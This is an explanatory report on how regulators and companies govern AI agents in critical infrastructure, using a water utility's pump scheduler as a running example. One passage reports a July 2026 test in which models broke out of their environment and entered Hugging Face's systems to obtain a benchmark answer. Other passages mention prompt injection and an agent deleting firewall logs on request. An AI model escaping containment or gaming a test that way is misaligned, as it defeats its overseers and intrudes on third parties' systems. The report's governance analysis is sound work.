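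The firmest warning is CISA's statement that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that language models can produce plausible but false information. "Safety" here means protection from physical harm, so the warning would apply to a language model that decides whether to shut down a pump when the pressure rises. It would probably not apply to one that proposes the next day's schedule, if separate equipment keeps the pumps within safe limits.

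The agencies do not describe any case that would justify an exception to their warning against using language models to make safety decisions. The warning appears in a table of risks but not in the NSA's list of key mitigations, which recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions. A manager who read only that list could conclude that a language model may make safety decisions as long as a person approves them.

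CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT, that AI systems may not meet the safety certification that infrastructure requires, and that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can complicate regulators' audits. An operator that follows the principles carefully may still have no accepted way to prove that its agent is safe.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published the second joint document, which deals specifically with agents. It mainly covers language-model agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT. A utility whose agent runs on the business network but writes set points to the SCADA system needs both documents.

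ASD's ACSC groups the risks into five categories. The examples in the table are invented scenarios from the guidance, so they illustrate how an agent could fail but not how often such failures happen.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
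| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves openings, such as permissions checked only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker compromises one of its components |
| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut or follows a malicious request | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
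| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread an error | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources, then accept false outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component or decision caused an outcome | Several agents update a record wrongly, and their separate logs do not show where the error began |

The categories overlap. The patching agent's deletion of the logs, for instance, involves both its misbehavior and its access to them. The categories are still a useful checklist, particularly the structural one, because a utility that tests each agent separately could miss faults that arise only when the agents work together.

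### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

ASD's ACSC advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to conflict with the guidance's opening statement that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". Neither the guidance nor the surveys and interviews of operators contain figures or named deployments to support that statement.

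The two statements are compatible if agents are doing minor tasks within important functions. An agent that drafts routine work orders for a power station supports a mission-critical service, but staff can correct a bad draft before anyone touches the equipment. Some operators may also have gone further than the agencies advise.

The rest of the guidance suggests that the agencies see the low-risk rule as a starting point and expect some organisations to go beyond it. They recommend requiring agreement between several agents as well as human approval for high-stakes actions, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. An organisation that strictly followed the low-risk rule would have little use for either measure. In the conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards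 mature.

The official advice to use AI agents for low-risk work is sensible, given how little evidence there is for agents in riskier work, but operators will struggle to apply it consistently because "low-risk" has no defined threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre tells operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Starting one pump at a water utility would rate as low-risk on all three. A schedule of 2,000 such actions could drain the tanks overnight, so the utility should assess the whole schedule as well as the individual commands. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, such as eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it.

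### The July 2026 note and NIST's planned profile

On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, published a note about an OpenAI test of its models' maximum cyber capability. OpenAI had given a benchmark task to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models broke out of the test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and the directorate cautions that the test does not reflect normal deployment.

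The test is weak evidence of how an ordinary office agent would behave, but better evidence that a capable agent may look for a way around a barrier that blocks its goal. This matters to an operator that relies on a single barrier.

The Australian Signals Directorate responded by repeating its advice with a slightly different emphasis. It encourages organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy no faster than confidence and assurance grow. It wants approval points for higher-risk activities, comprehensive logs, and the ability to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. The new advice drops the word "only" from the May guidance but still refers readers to that document.

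NIST is preparing a critical infrastructure profile, a version of its AI risk framework adapted to these sectors. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plans in April. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to suppliers. Examples in the note include agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously within tested guardrails, and optimisation systems that alert supervisors and gradually reduce their functions when conditions worsen.

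The concept note is more encouraging in tone than the May guidance, since one aim is to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents". But Sheh and Stanley also list deterministic behaviour among infrastructure's stringent needs, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Language models with built-in randomness do not naturally behave this way. The profile could resolve this by requiring determinism only of the equipment that limits the agent, but the concept note leaves the question open and asks operators where existing guidance is confusing or contradictory. NIST is also revising the parent framework, so operators that adopt the current version will probably need to update their work.

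### Keeping an agent bounded, visible and reconstructable

These laws and recommendations give operators good reason to keep their systems within set limits, and to make sure that staff can see what the systems are doing and investigators can work out afterwards what happened. Operators already try to do this with conventional automation, but each part is harder with an agent.

Engineers can read a conventional pump controller's program to see which commands it can issue, but they cannot determine this from a language-model agent's written instructions. The agent is limited instead by its tools and permissions, and by any equipment that can reject its commands. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO report that takes this approach, placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. They conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt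 it and take back control in time.

Operators need to know which agents they have before they can monitor them. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them, with logs of the components' inputs and outputs. ASD's ACSC goes further for agents and advises monitoring their internal steps, tool calls and changes of privilege. It also warns that agents' tools may act outside the monitored area and that agents can work faster than people can follow. A live display is therefore not enough if an agent can finish its work before anyone reads the display.

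Investigators depend on records made at the time to reconstruct why an AI agent acted as it did. They cannot reliably rerun a language-model agent to find out, because its output varies between runs. A learned controller's actions are usually easier to reconstruct, because its output can often be reproduced if the utility has kept the exact version and sensor readings.

If one of the water utility's tanks overflowed, an investigator would need the schedule, the tank levels and prices that the agent received, the agent's instructions and memory, the model version, each tool call, the name of whoever approved the schedule, and the commands that SCADA sent. CISA advises giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, if an agent used the shift supervisor's login, the logs would attribute its actions to the supervisor.

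The volume of data need not be a problem here. Six months of pump commands, at 2,000 a day, is about 365,000 entries, but they would link to only about 180 agent records if the agent ran once each evening to schedule the pumps. Agents that work continuously and delegate to one another are much harder to document. ASD's ACSC notes that their logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured. An operator could therefore keep everything the law requires and still be unable to find the relevant decision.

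## Who approves an agent and who answers for it

Detailed accounts of how organisations approve AI agents and decide who answers for them come mostly from software companies, banks and government offices. They describe a process that power and water operators could follow, not what those operators do now. The usual steps are a proposal, an entry in an inventory, a risk rating, a review, a named owner, conditions of use, and fresh approval when something important changes. No single account covers every step, so this sequence combines several.

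### Singapore's framework and its company cases

Several of the accounts appear in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that build or buy language-model agents. The government launched the first edition on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. The framework is voluntary, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks*.

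IMDA's framework has four parts: assessing and limiting the risks before deployment, making people accountable, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and preparing users to work with it responsibly. IMDA holds that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee an agent remain accountable for its actions. It also accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent once an organisation has many.

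The May edition added more than ten company cases. The cases are unusually specific, but the companies are describing their own work, and some sell the products they describe. In the cases discussed here, the companies report no error rates for their approval arrangements, and no agent controls physical equipment.

### From proposal to conditions of use

A proposal should describe the intended use as well as the product. An Australian participant told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff were using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". At PwC Singapore, which built a set of agents to draft sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" confirms that the application meets a real business need and suits its purpose. IMDA says that ordinary software with fixed steps will serve some tasks better than an agent.

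The proposed agent then goes into an inventory. IMDA recommends using a central system to issue and track each agent's own identity and permissions, and tying each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This is meant to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. Issuing identities centrally also means the operator relies less on staff remembering to register their agents, because an agent without an identity cannot log in to systems that require one. An agent could still use an employee's login, so the inventory will not include every agent.

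IMDA rates risk by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The damage depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether staff can reverse the changes. Failure is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complex, several agents interact, or outsiders can supply text that the agent reads. Agents from outside suppliers need extra thought because the buyer may see little of how they work.

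Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, used a simpler test for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts once the requester confirms its proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For the next 30%, such as correcting how data passes between two systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

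Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible, which seems too generous. Staff can reset a password again, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, they cannot undo what the impostor has already read. A utility that copies this test should ask whether it can reverse the consequences as well as the action.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts proposed agents into five levels, which determine who reviews them. The levels depend on an agent's permissions, the data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those at the middle levels go through the company's established AI impact assessment. The team that reviews the company's overall IT design assesses agents at the higher levels, with testing where appropriate. Before allowing the most independent agents, MSD also wants software in place that enforces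 its policies while they run. It was still building that software when IMDA published the case.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that some Australian operators have a separate process for exceptions, in which someone formally accepts the risk of a use the normal rules would not allow. This is reasonable for urgent work, provided the operators record who accepted the risk and the date the exception ends.

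Someone must also answer for an agent once it is approved. In PwC's case, the use case owner answers for responsible use and human oversight of the agents. A technology risk team advises on controls and access, the development team maintains the application and manages model updates, and staff must check the drafts before using them. Clinton reports that security executives from five US sectors believe accountability belongs with the board. A board cannot follow individual agents, but it can set limits on what agents may do and appoint a manager to answer for each one. At a water utility, that manager should probably come from operations and needs the authority to stop the agent.

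Finally, an approval sets conditions on what an agent may do and when. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot decide whether to accept a customer. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, also limits its payroll agent by time. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. A utility could do the same with a pump-scheduling agent, so that the agent's permission lapses unless its owner renews it.

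### Fresh approval after a change

IMDA advises organisations to categorise changes and decide in advance which will trigger a review, because a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it. The obvious triggers are a new model, a new tool and a new purpose.

Opening an agent to new users can matter just as much. Stability Solutions, which builds data verification systems, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. It considered its first agent for outsiders riskier because strangers could try to manipulate it. It restricted that agent to selected data and had employees check incoming messages before they reached the agent.

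Suppliers can defeat this step by changing an agent without the operator's knowledge. One Australian participant complained to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors "change the model whenever they want", and that nobody outside could tell which model was running. An agent could then keep the same name and permissions in the inventory but behave differently from when the committee approved it.

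### Whether existing oversight structures fit agents

Large organisations already have units that approve IT projects. Schmitz and colleagues examined whether such units in German government could handle agents too. They held six semi-structured interviews with officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency, and used open coding, developing their categories from the answers. They recruited all the participants through a certificate course on AI that the first author coordinated.

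The officials described strong but separate controls. Data protection, cyber security and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or person, often with the power to veto a project. They became involved at particular events, such as when a project started, began using a new kind of data, moved from proof of concept to internal prototype, or added a feature. After approval, oversight generally stopped until the next event. Formal structures existed mostly where the law required them, and only one participant's organisation had an AI-specific body with formal authority.

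Participants often described the relationship between project teams and compliance teams as adversarial. Reviews could take several rounds, and some teams cut back their projects before showing them to the compliance unit. This might be a good result if it removed a risky function nobody needed, but it could also mean that reviewers never saw what the team really wanted to do. The study cannot distinguish between the two. At least some of the complaints came from people whose projects were under review, and compliance staff might describe the relationship differently.

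Schmitz and colleagues conclude that specialist units could probably test agents before deployment and audit them occasionally. They doubt that separate units and one-off approvals can provide continuous oversight, because agents would generate far too many events for staff to refer each one to another department. Most participants supported giving more responsibility to the departments that use the technology. Participants who had worked with mixed teams, which brought compliance experts into project management, reported more successful projects and smoother reviews.

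The officials mostly described oversight of ordinary digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are largely the researchers' own. Six people from one course are also a narrow basis for advice to utilities. The findings are still relevant because many water companies are public bodies with similar divisions between departments. The findings also suggest a problem with moving oversight to the users. The officials said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and tended to see extra oversight duties as a burden.

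### AI-GRACE: from a duty to a working control

A committee can approve an agent on the condition that it "must not endanger supply" without anyone checking whether the organisation can enforce this. *AI-GRACE* (Agentic Intelligence: Governance, Risk, Assurance, Controls, and Evidence) proposes a method for addressing this problem (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026).

The team begins with an objective, a legal duty or a serious risk, and states the outcome it requires. It then works out what it must demonstrate before relying on the agent, what it must restrict while the agent runs, and what records it must keep. From these it lists the technical capabilities it needs, each with an owner and a pass mark. It compares them with what the organisation already has and labels each one sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A testing tool the organisation already owns counts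 as sufficient only if it can test this particular use.

The worked example is a fictional bank whose assistant helps customers pay bills. Payment law requires the customer's consent, and one risk is that someone changes the payee after the customer approves the payment. The bank must therefore show before release that its systems reject a payment with a changed payee. In operation, a payment service outside the agent compares each payment's details with those the customer approved. The bank also keeps linked records of the proposal, the approval and the completed transaction. Since several of these capabilities are missing at the start, the bank authorises engineering and testing but not deployment.

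Cuneo and colleagues also summarise how independently an agent may act, on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0: Assist | Find, summarise or present information |
| 1: Recommend | Recommend an action that a person then decides on and carries out |
| 2: Act with approval | Carry out each consequential action after a person approves it |
| 3: Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval |
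| 4: High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision, still within limits |

A detailed list of permitted actions, prohibited actions and limits determines what the agent may do, while the level is only a label. AI-GRACE calls this list an Agent Operating Envelope, which is different from the physical operating envelope of a pump.

No one has tested whether the method improves decisions. Cuneo and colleagues built it from professional observations and a deliberate selection of standards and literature, and they say they have not validated it empirically. They suggest comparing it with existing practice on matched cases, with independent reviewers counting the requirements that each approach missed. They leave a version for critical infrastructure to future work. The logic is sound enough to use as a checklist, but a utility should expect to spend considerable time on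 the records.

### An approval record for the pump scheduler

The table adapts the minimum record in AI-GRACE to the water utility's pump scheduler. The details are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep tanks above their agreed minimum levels and reduce the electricity bill |
| Alternative considered | The existing schedule, which runs on fixed rules |
| Pass mark | Lower electricity costs over three months, with no more low-level alarms than under the existing schedule |
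| Owner | Head of network operations, who can suspend the agent at any time |
| Inventory entry | The agent's identity, model version, instructions, supplier and integrator |
| Duties | Cyber and supply-chain risk management; any required firefighting reserve |
| Risk rating | High, because one schedule controls 2,000 pump actions and could drain tanks overnight |
| Permitted actions | Read tank levels, fetch electricity prices, propose one schedule a day |
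| Prohibited actions | Change alarm limits, alter its own permissions, send email, buy electricity |
| Conditions | The shift supervisor approves each schedule; without approval, the stations keep to the fixed rules |
| Evidence and gaps | Simulator results available; no test yet with live data |
| Decision | Approved for a parallel trial only, for three months |
| Triggers for fresh approval | A new model, tool or purpose; more stations; a change in the fire reserve; an unexplained low tank |

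The duties row shows why a committee needs more than a list of policies. Suppose the utility has to keep a quarter of one tank in reserve for firefighting. A schedule could break that rule if demand rose suddenly overnight. Before deployment, the utility should test schedules against such a rise. During operation, it needs a check outside the agent that rejects any schedule likely to use the reserve. It must also keep the forecast and the tank readings so that an investigator can compare them.

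The utility may already have a low-level alarm, but an alarm that sounds after the reserve has begun to fall would count as only partially sufficient. The committee can still approve a parallel trial, but it should not let the agent write schedules to the SCADA system until someone has built and tested the missing check.

The record lists the agent at level 1 for the trial because it only proposes schedules. If the utility later lets the agent carry out each schedule after the supervisor approves it, the agent moves to level 2. This expands its authority, so it needs a new decision under AI-GRACE, even if the model and instructions have not changed.

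### Operator, integrator and model supplier

A utility may deal with several companies. The model supplier trains and provides the language model. The integrator writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the tank data and the SCADA system. The operator chooses the task, grants access and runs the pumps. IMDA distinguishes further roles, such as platform and tool providers, and notes that one organisation may fill several roles.

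Suppose the supplier updates the model and the scheduler begins to misread the price data. The supplier tested the new model on general tasks, but the integrator tested the pump application with the old one. The utility relied on the integrator's results, and its shift supervisor approved a schedule that looked normal. Nobody tested the pump application with the new model. Cuneo and colleagues call for testing the assembled system along the path it will use in practice, because a model's safe answers do not establish that it will use its tools safely.

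Contracts can cover part of this. IMDA advises organisations to agree on security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection with outside parties, and to request features such as separate identities for agents and logs of their tool calls. For the scheduler, the utility would also want notice of model changes, continued access to the old version while the new one is tested, and a clear statement of who does the testing. If a supplier refuses, IMDA advises looking for another product or giving the agent a narrower task. Narrowing the task may be more realistic for a small utility, which has little chance of changing a large model supplier's terms.

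Operators disagree about how much checking suppliers need. Some participants told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that they could manage the risk through ordinary purchasing checks because they were dealing with "big trusted vendors", while others questioned what controls those vendors had. A vendor's good reputation is some reason to expect it to handle data carefully, but it is little evidence of whether the vendor's latest model will schedule pumps correctly. Independent testing may become easier to buy. In October 2026 IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

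A contract can make a supplier pay for a failure, but in IMDA's view the deploying organisation still answers for what the agent did. Responsibility can also become unclear inside the operator. If the approval record simply names the shift supervisor as responsible for checking schedules, the supervisor may be blamed for a fault they had neither the time nor the information to find. Before relying on this check, the owner should have to show that the supervisor can do it.

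### Are committees too slow?

The argument against committees is that staff and suppliers will go ahead without waiting for their approval. Some Australian participants said that staff kept using tools informally because approved ones were slow to arrive, and the German officials described long rounds of review. In one of the US sectors that Clinton summarised, adoption outpaced even a well-funded programme with review boards.

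Supporters of risk rating reply that a committee needs to see only a few cases. MSD's process works on this principle, but the company has not published how many proposals take each route or how long they wait. The Dayos figures, in which only 10% of requests fall into the highest tier, cover requests handled by one agent after it went live, so they do not show how many new agents would need a committee.

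Using a rating to decide which proposals go to the committee could prevent a backlog of new proposals, but later changes to the agents could still overload the committee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility receives 40 proposals a year and its committee can review 24. If every proposal goes to the committee, 16 are still waiting at the end of the year. If the rating sends only one in four, the committee has 10 to review. Now suppose that all 40 agents are in use and that the model, tools or purpose of each is changed four times a year, for a total of 160 changes. If one in ten changes needs the committee, it has 16 more reviews. With the 10 new proposals, that makes 26, two more than it can handle.

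Risk rating therefore seems a good answer to the objection for new agents, but only if the operator also sorts later changes by risk. It also depends on honest ratings. A team that expects a hostile review has a reason to call its agent harmless, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the low ratings.

A committee can also save time by approving a small first stage. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first limited its AI coding assistants to its own employees and low-risk systems, and barred external tools. GovTech used that period to build logging and other safeguards for a wider release. One of the law firm's partners contributed to the framework, so the firm's praise for the case is not independent.

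### Four- and five-year cycles

Australian operators frequently told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that planning, budgeting and approval in regulated organisations moved too slowly for AI, a separate problem that faster committees would not solve. One participant said that an operator with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" to benefit from an emerging technology. Another said that operators on four-year regulatory cycles could miss opportunities if they did not foresee the investment early.

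Many utilities are monopolies whose regulators often set prices or revenue several years ahead, so money for anything unplanned can be hard to find. A utility that settled a five-year plan in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, would still be working under it in 2026. Governments also have trouble keeping up. Nine months after launching its framework, Singapore was reviewing and strengthening its rules for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

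The complaint about slow approval is more convincing for office tools than for agents that control equipment. Staff can start using a public chatbot the same day, so a long wait for an approved one encourages them to bypass the rules. Nobody can casually install a pump scheduler in a SCADA system, and the utility would need months to test it anyway. The utility forgoes possible electricity savings while it waits, but that may be reasonable if the product is still changing quickly.

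Operators could also reserve money in their plans for a goal, such as cutting pumping costs, without naming a product. They could then choose between an agent and ordinary software when they are ready to buy.

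## AI the operator did not choose: staff tools, supplier features and other organisations' agents

An approval committee can only review the AI that somebody brings to it. At the water utility, the committee might never find out if staff pasted a pump report into a chatbot on their own phones, if the maintenance software supplier added an agent in a routine update, or if a customer's agent filed a fault report on the utility's website.

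### Unapproved chatbots at 26 of 27 operators

In the CSIRO interviews, leaders at 26 of the 27 Australian operators told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that their staff used AI tools without approval. One participant put the share at "close to 80 or 90% of people". These are leaders' impressions, and nobody counted users. The other operator had seen no unapproved use and credited its decision to block such tools when ChatGPT was first becoming popular.

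Participants said that operational staff, office workers, developers, managers and system administrators used AI without approval. One admitted preparing a technical report this way. ChatGPT was the most common tool, and people mainly used it to draft and summarise documents or to look up regulations and technical background. Some uploaded spreadsheets for analysis, and developers used AI to write and debug code.

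No participant reported the use of unapproved AI tools in a safety-critical task. However, some staff used these tools to write training materials, and participants doubted that people always checked the output, so an error in a training document could eventually affect operations in the control room.

Most of the reasons participants gave for staff use of unapproved AI tools were mundane. The tools save time, cost little or nothing, and are already on people's phones, while an approved version needs a budget. Some operators' databases date from the 1980s, so an outside tool can seem far more capable than anything in the office. Staff also took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, and training often didn't mention unapproved use.

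At several operators, people used ChatGPT before any policy existed, and some kept using it after an approved tool arrived because the approved tool lacked a function they wanted. Faster approval would therefore probably reduce unapproved AI use without ending it.

### What staff uploaded

Staff shared engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys with public AI tools. At one operator, staff breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Another operator's data loss prevention software, which checks for sensitive material leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were false alarms, and the software would not have detected uploads from personal phones.

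Participants reported no malicious leaks and no serious harm. Several played down the incidents, in one case because the material contained no customer data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues rightly argue that whether material contains customer data is the wrong test for critical infrastructure. A drawing of a pumping station may contain no personal data and still help someone plan an attack. Once an employee uploads the drawing, the operator can no longer control who stores it or for how long, although the upload does not itself give it to an attacker.

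The CSIRO team describes three pathways by which AI use escapes an operator's controls:

- **Boundary bypass:** staff send data to an outside service that the operator does not monitor.
- **Capability expansion:** approved software gains an AI function, or staff put it to a new use, and nobody reassesses it.
- **Governance circumvention:** technically skilled staff install models or build their own AI tools without review.

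The team calls the combined result "assurance erosion", meaning that an operator can appear compliant while losing the records it would need to prove compliance. Its model covers people using AI interactively and excludes autonomous agents, although people who circumvent governance could also introduce such agents.

### The case for and against blocking

Most operators combined several controls. The weaknesses in the table are partly the participants' own observations and partly inferences from how each control works.

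| Control | Reported practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A few operators blocked all unapproved tools and others blocked particular ones; all blocked DeepSeek, following government advice | Staff can switch to personal phones |
| Monitoring | Software logs which tools people use and flags uploads, and managers follow up | The data may already have left |
| Warnings | Splash screens tell staff not to share sensitive data | Staff can click past them |
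| Disabling functions | Operators switch off agent features or personal licences but keep the core tool | An update may add new functions |
| Exceptions | Someone formally accepts the risk of a particular use | The use may change after acceptance |
| Approved substitutes | Operators provide a tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, or a secure area for experiments | Staff may prefer a public tool |
| Training | Mandatory courses cover generative AI and sensitive data | Courses rarely discuss shadow AI itself |

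The study did not measure whether any of these controls reduced unapproved use.

Many participants opposed a blanket block on public AI tools. They said staff would move to personal devices, where the operator could not see what they were doing or talk to them about it. Staff who are blocked from uploading a document can still photograph it on the screen. Participants also worried that blocking would damage trust and discourage innovation. Some used monitoring to learn which tools staff wanted before deciding what to buy. A few operators blocked public tools only after providing a substitute.

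Only one operator observed no shadow AI, and its case is weak evidence for blocking because it may be unable to see its employees' phones. A better argument for blocking is that it makes large disclosures much less convenient. Uploading a folder of 300 drawings from a work computer takes a minute, but few people will photograph 300 drawings to save time on a report. Some participants compared a ban on AI to a ban on pens or phones, but the comparison with pens is poor because uploading a document to an AI tool gives another company a copy.

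Blocking also makes more sense for agents than for chatbots. An employee can ask a chatbot about a pump from any phone, but an agent can change a work order only if it has access to the utility's systems, and the utility controls that access. The main gap in this control is any system that staff can open from a personal device, because an agent in the browser could act through the employee's login. The utility could reasonably allow monitored use of chatbots while keeping agent functions off until someone has assessed them.

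### Why an assessment goes out of date

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the country's industry department. Participants in the CSIRO interviews also described suppliers turning on features without much warning, and curious employees trying them before the security team had looked at them. One participant said that references to AI could be "embedded in small text".

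Suppose the water utility assessed its maintenance software at purchase, checking where the software stored tickets, who could read them and what it could change. A later update adds a button that summarises tickets by sending their text to another company's language model. Another update lets the model open work orders, and a third replaces the model.

The product has kept its name, contract and user accounts, but the original assessment no longer describes it. Data now goes to a company that the reviewers never considered. Summarising contractors' tickets also exposes the model to prompt injection, and once the model can open work orders, a successful injection can cause work to be done.

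An assessment can also become outdated when the software stays the same but people use it differently. One participant in the CSIRO study was concerned that AI analysis in an approved tool could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Limiting which files a person may open was a reasonable safeguard when nobody had time to read 400 files and combine the details, but a language model can do this in minutes. At a utility, someone with legitimate access to rosters, outage notices and site maps could use a model to work out which stations will be unstaffed and without backup next week. The reviewers would have to consider what a person can work out from the files as well as which files they can open.

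### What contract terms can do

Contracts can reduce these surprises. Four terms are particularly relevant to supplier changes, though none removes the need for testing.

**Notice of change** gives the utility time to test an update if it has a test ready. It might keep 50 old maintenance tickets with known correct priorities and run each new version on them. This would catch a large drop in quality but could easily miss a smaller one. A model that gets 6% of tickets wrong would still get all 50 right about one time in 20. The contract should also define "change" broadly, because new instructions or a new search function can alter an agent's behaviour as much as a new model.

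**A pinned version** is a model version that the supplier agrees to keep running until the customer is ready to change versions. Pinning lets the utility rely on its test results for longer, but a language model's output still varies randomly, and the supplier may still change the software around the model. Old versions also miss improvements, and suppliers eventually retire them.

**A right to switch off** the AI function is probably the most useful of the four, because the utility can use it without first understanding what changed. It works only if the supplier has built a separate switch for the function and staff can still do the job without it. The utility should also ask for new agent functions to be off by default. Otherwise, it may not discover them until people already depend on them.

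A list of components, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, names the models, data sources and outside services in a product. If researchers find a flaw in a model, the utility can quickly check which of its products use that model. The list does not show how the components behave together, and it is only as current as the supplier's last revision.

All these terms are hard to enforce if the customer cannot see which model is running. Repeating the 50-ticket test every month would reveal some changes the supplier has not announced. Some CSIRO participants doubted whether contracts stop suppliers from using customers' data to improve their own products. An operator's contract also does not cover subscriptions that employees buy personally.

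### What one supplier discloses

Buyers can learn something about a supplier's agents from what the supplier publishes, but there is little evidence on this. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 public documents from one supplier, Microsoft. It defined 16 indicators, such as whether the company logs its agents' behaviour and whether it discloses incidents, then searched the documents for 306 keywords and classified 142 relevant excerpts. Microsoft is a useful case for Australian operators because the CSIRO participants often mentioned Copilot.

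The documents were strongest on identity, logging, testing before release, and tools that let customers control agents. Microsoft describes giving each agent its own identity and helping administrators find agents with no accountable owner. It also describes audit records that show what an agent decided, what data it used and whether a person reviewed the decision. An operator could use these features to keep its inventory current.

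Simons and colleagues found much less about public incident reports, emergency shutdown and remedies for people harmed by an agent. Microsoft stated that AI malfunction caused no "incident-level events" in 2024, but the researchers question how the company defined them. In the documents, "remediation" generally meant fixing security problems, not compensating people.

The findings on stopping agents are inconsistent. The researchers write in their discussion that the documents did not cover rapid intervention, but their detailed results include Microsoft software that detects and stops risky actions while an agent runs. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft offers customers ways to stop particular actions but has not publicly committed to shutting down a dangerous agent.

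Simons and colleagues suggest that companies disclose most where safety features also help to sell products. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that evidence from one company cannot establish it. They did not verify that the measures work, and a measure missing from public documents may still exist. They also have not yet tested whether independent readers would classify the excerpts the same way. An operator can still use the areas of weak disclosure to draw up questions for a supplier before signing a contract.

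Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to provide human oversight and access controls. The contract may therefore require a utility to supervise an agent, even if the utility bought it because the supplier seemed responsible.

### Agents run by customers, suppliers and partners

Even an operator that controls its staff and suppliers can encounter agents that belong to someone else. A customer might report a leak through an AI browser, which can fill in forms and press buttons for its user. If the utility's own agent answers, it is interacting with another agent, although the utility designed and tested it for people.

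Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and suppliers of agents. They found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected several agents on purpose. When companies dealt with each other, one side was often still human. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, which are represented by people. Much of the report therefore concerns problems that the researchers expect as more organisations adopt agents.

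The report sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds them all. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Water-utility example | What the utility controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | The pump scheduler sends its plan to the utility's own maintenance agent | Every agent and the connections between them |
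| Federated governance | Several organisations under a shared framework | The scheduler buys electricity on a platform where other companies' agents also trade | Its own agent, with shared rules for the rest |
| Open environment | No common authority | An unknown customer's agent contacts the fault-reporting service | Only its own agent and what that agent accepts |

Under singular governance, the operator can apply every control itself. Telstra's trial of agents that repair network outages belongs in this tier. An agent stays in this tier even if another company supplies its language model, because Reid and colleagues treat the operator and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

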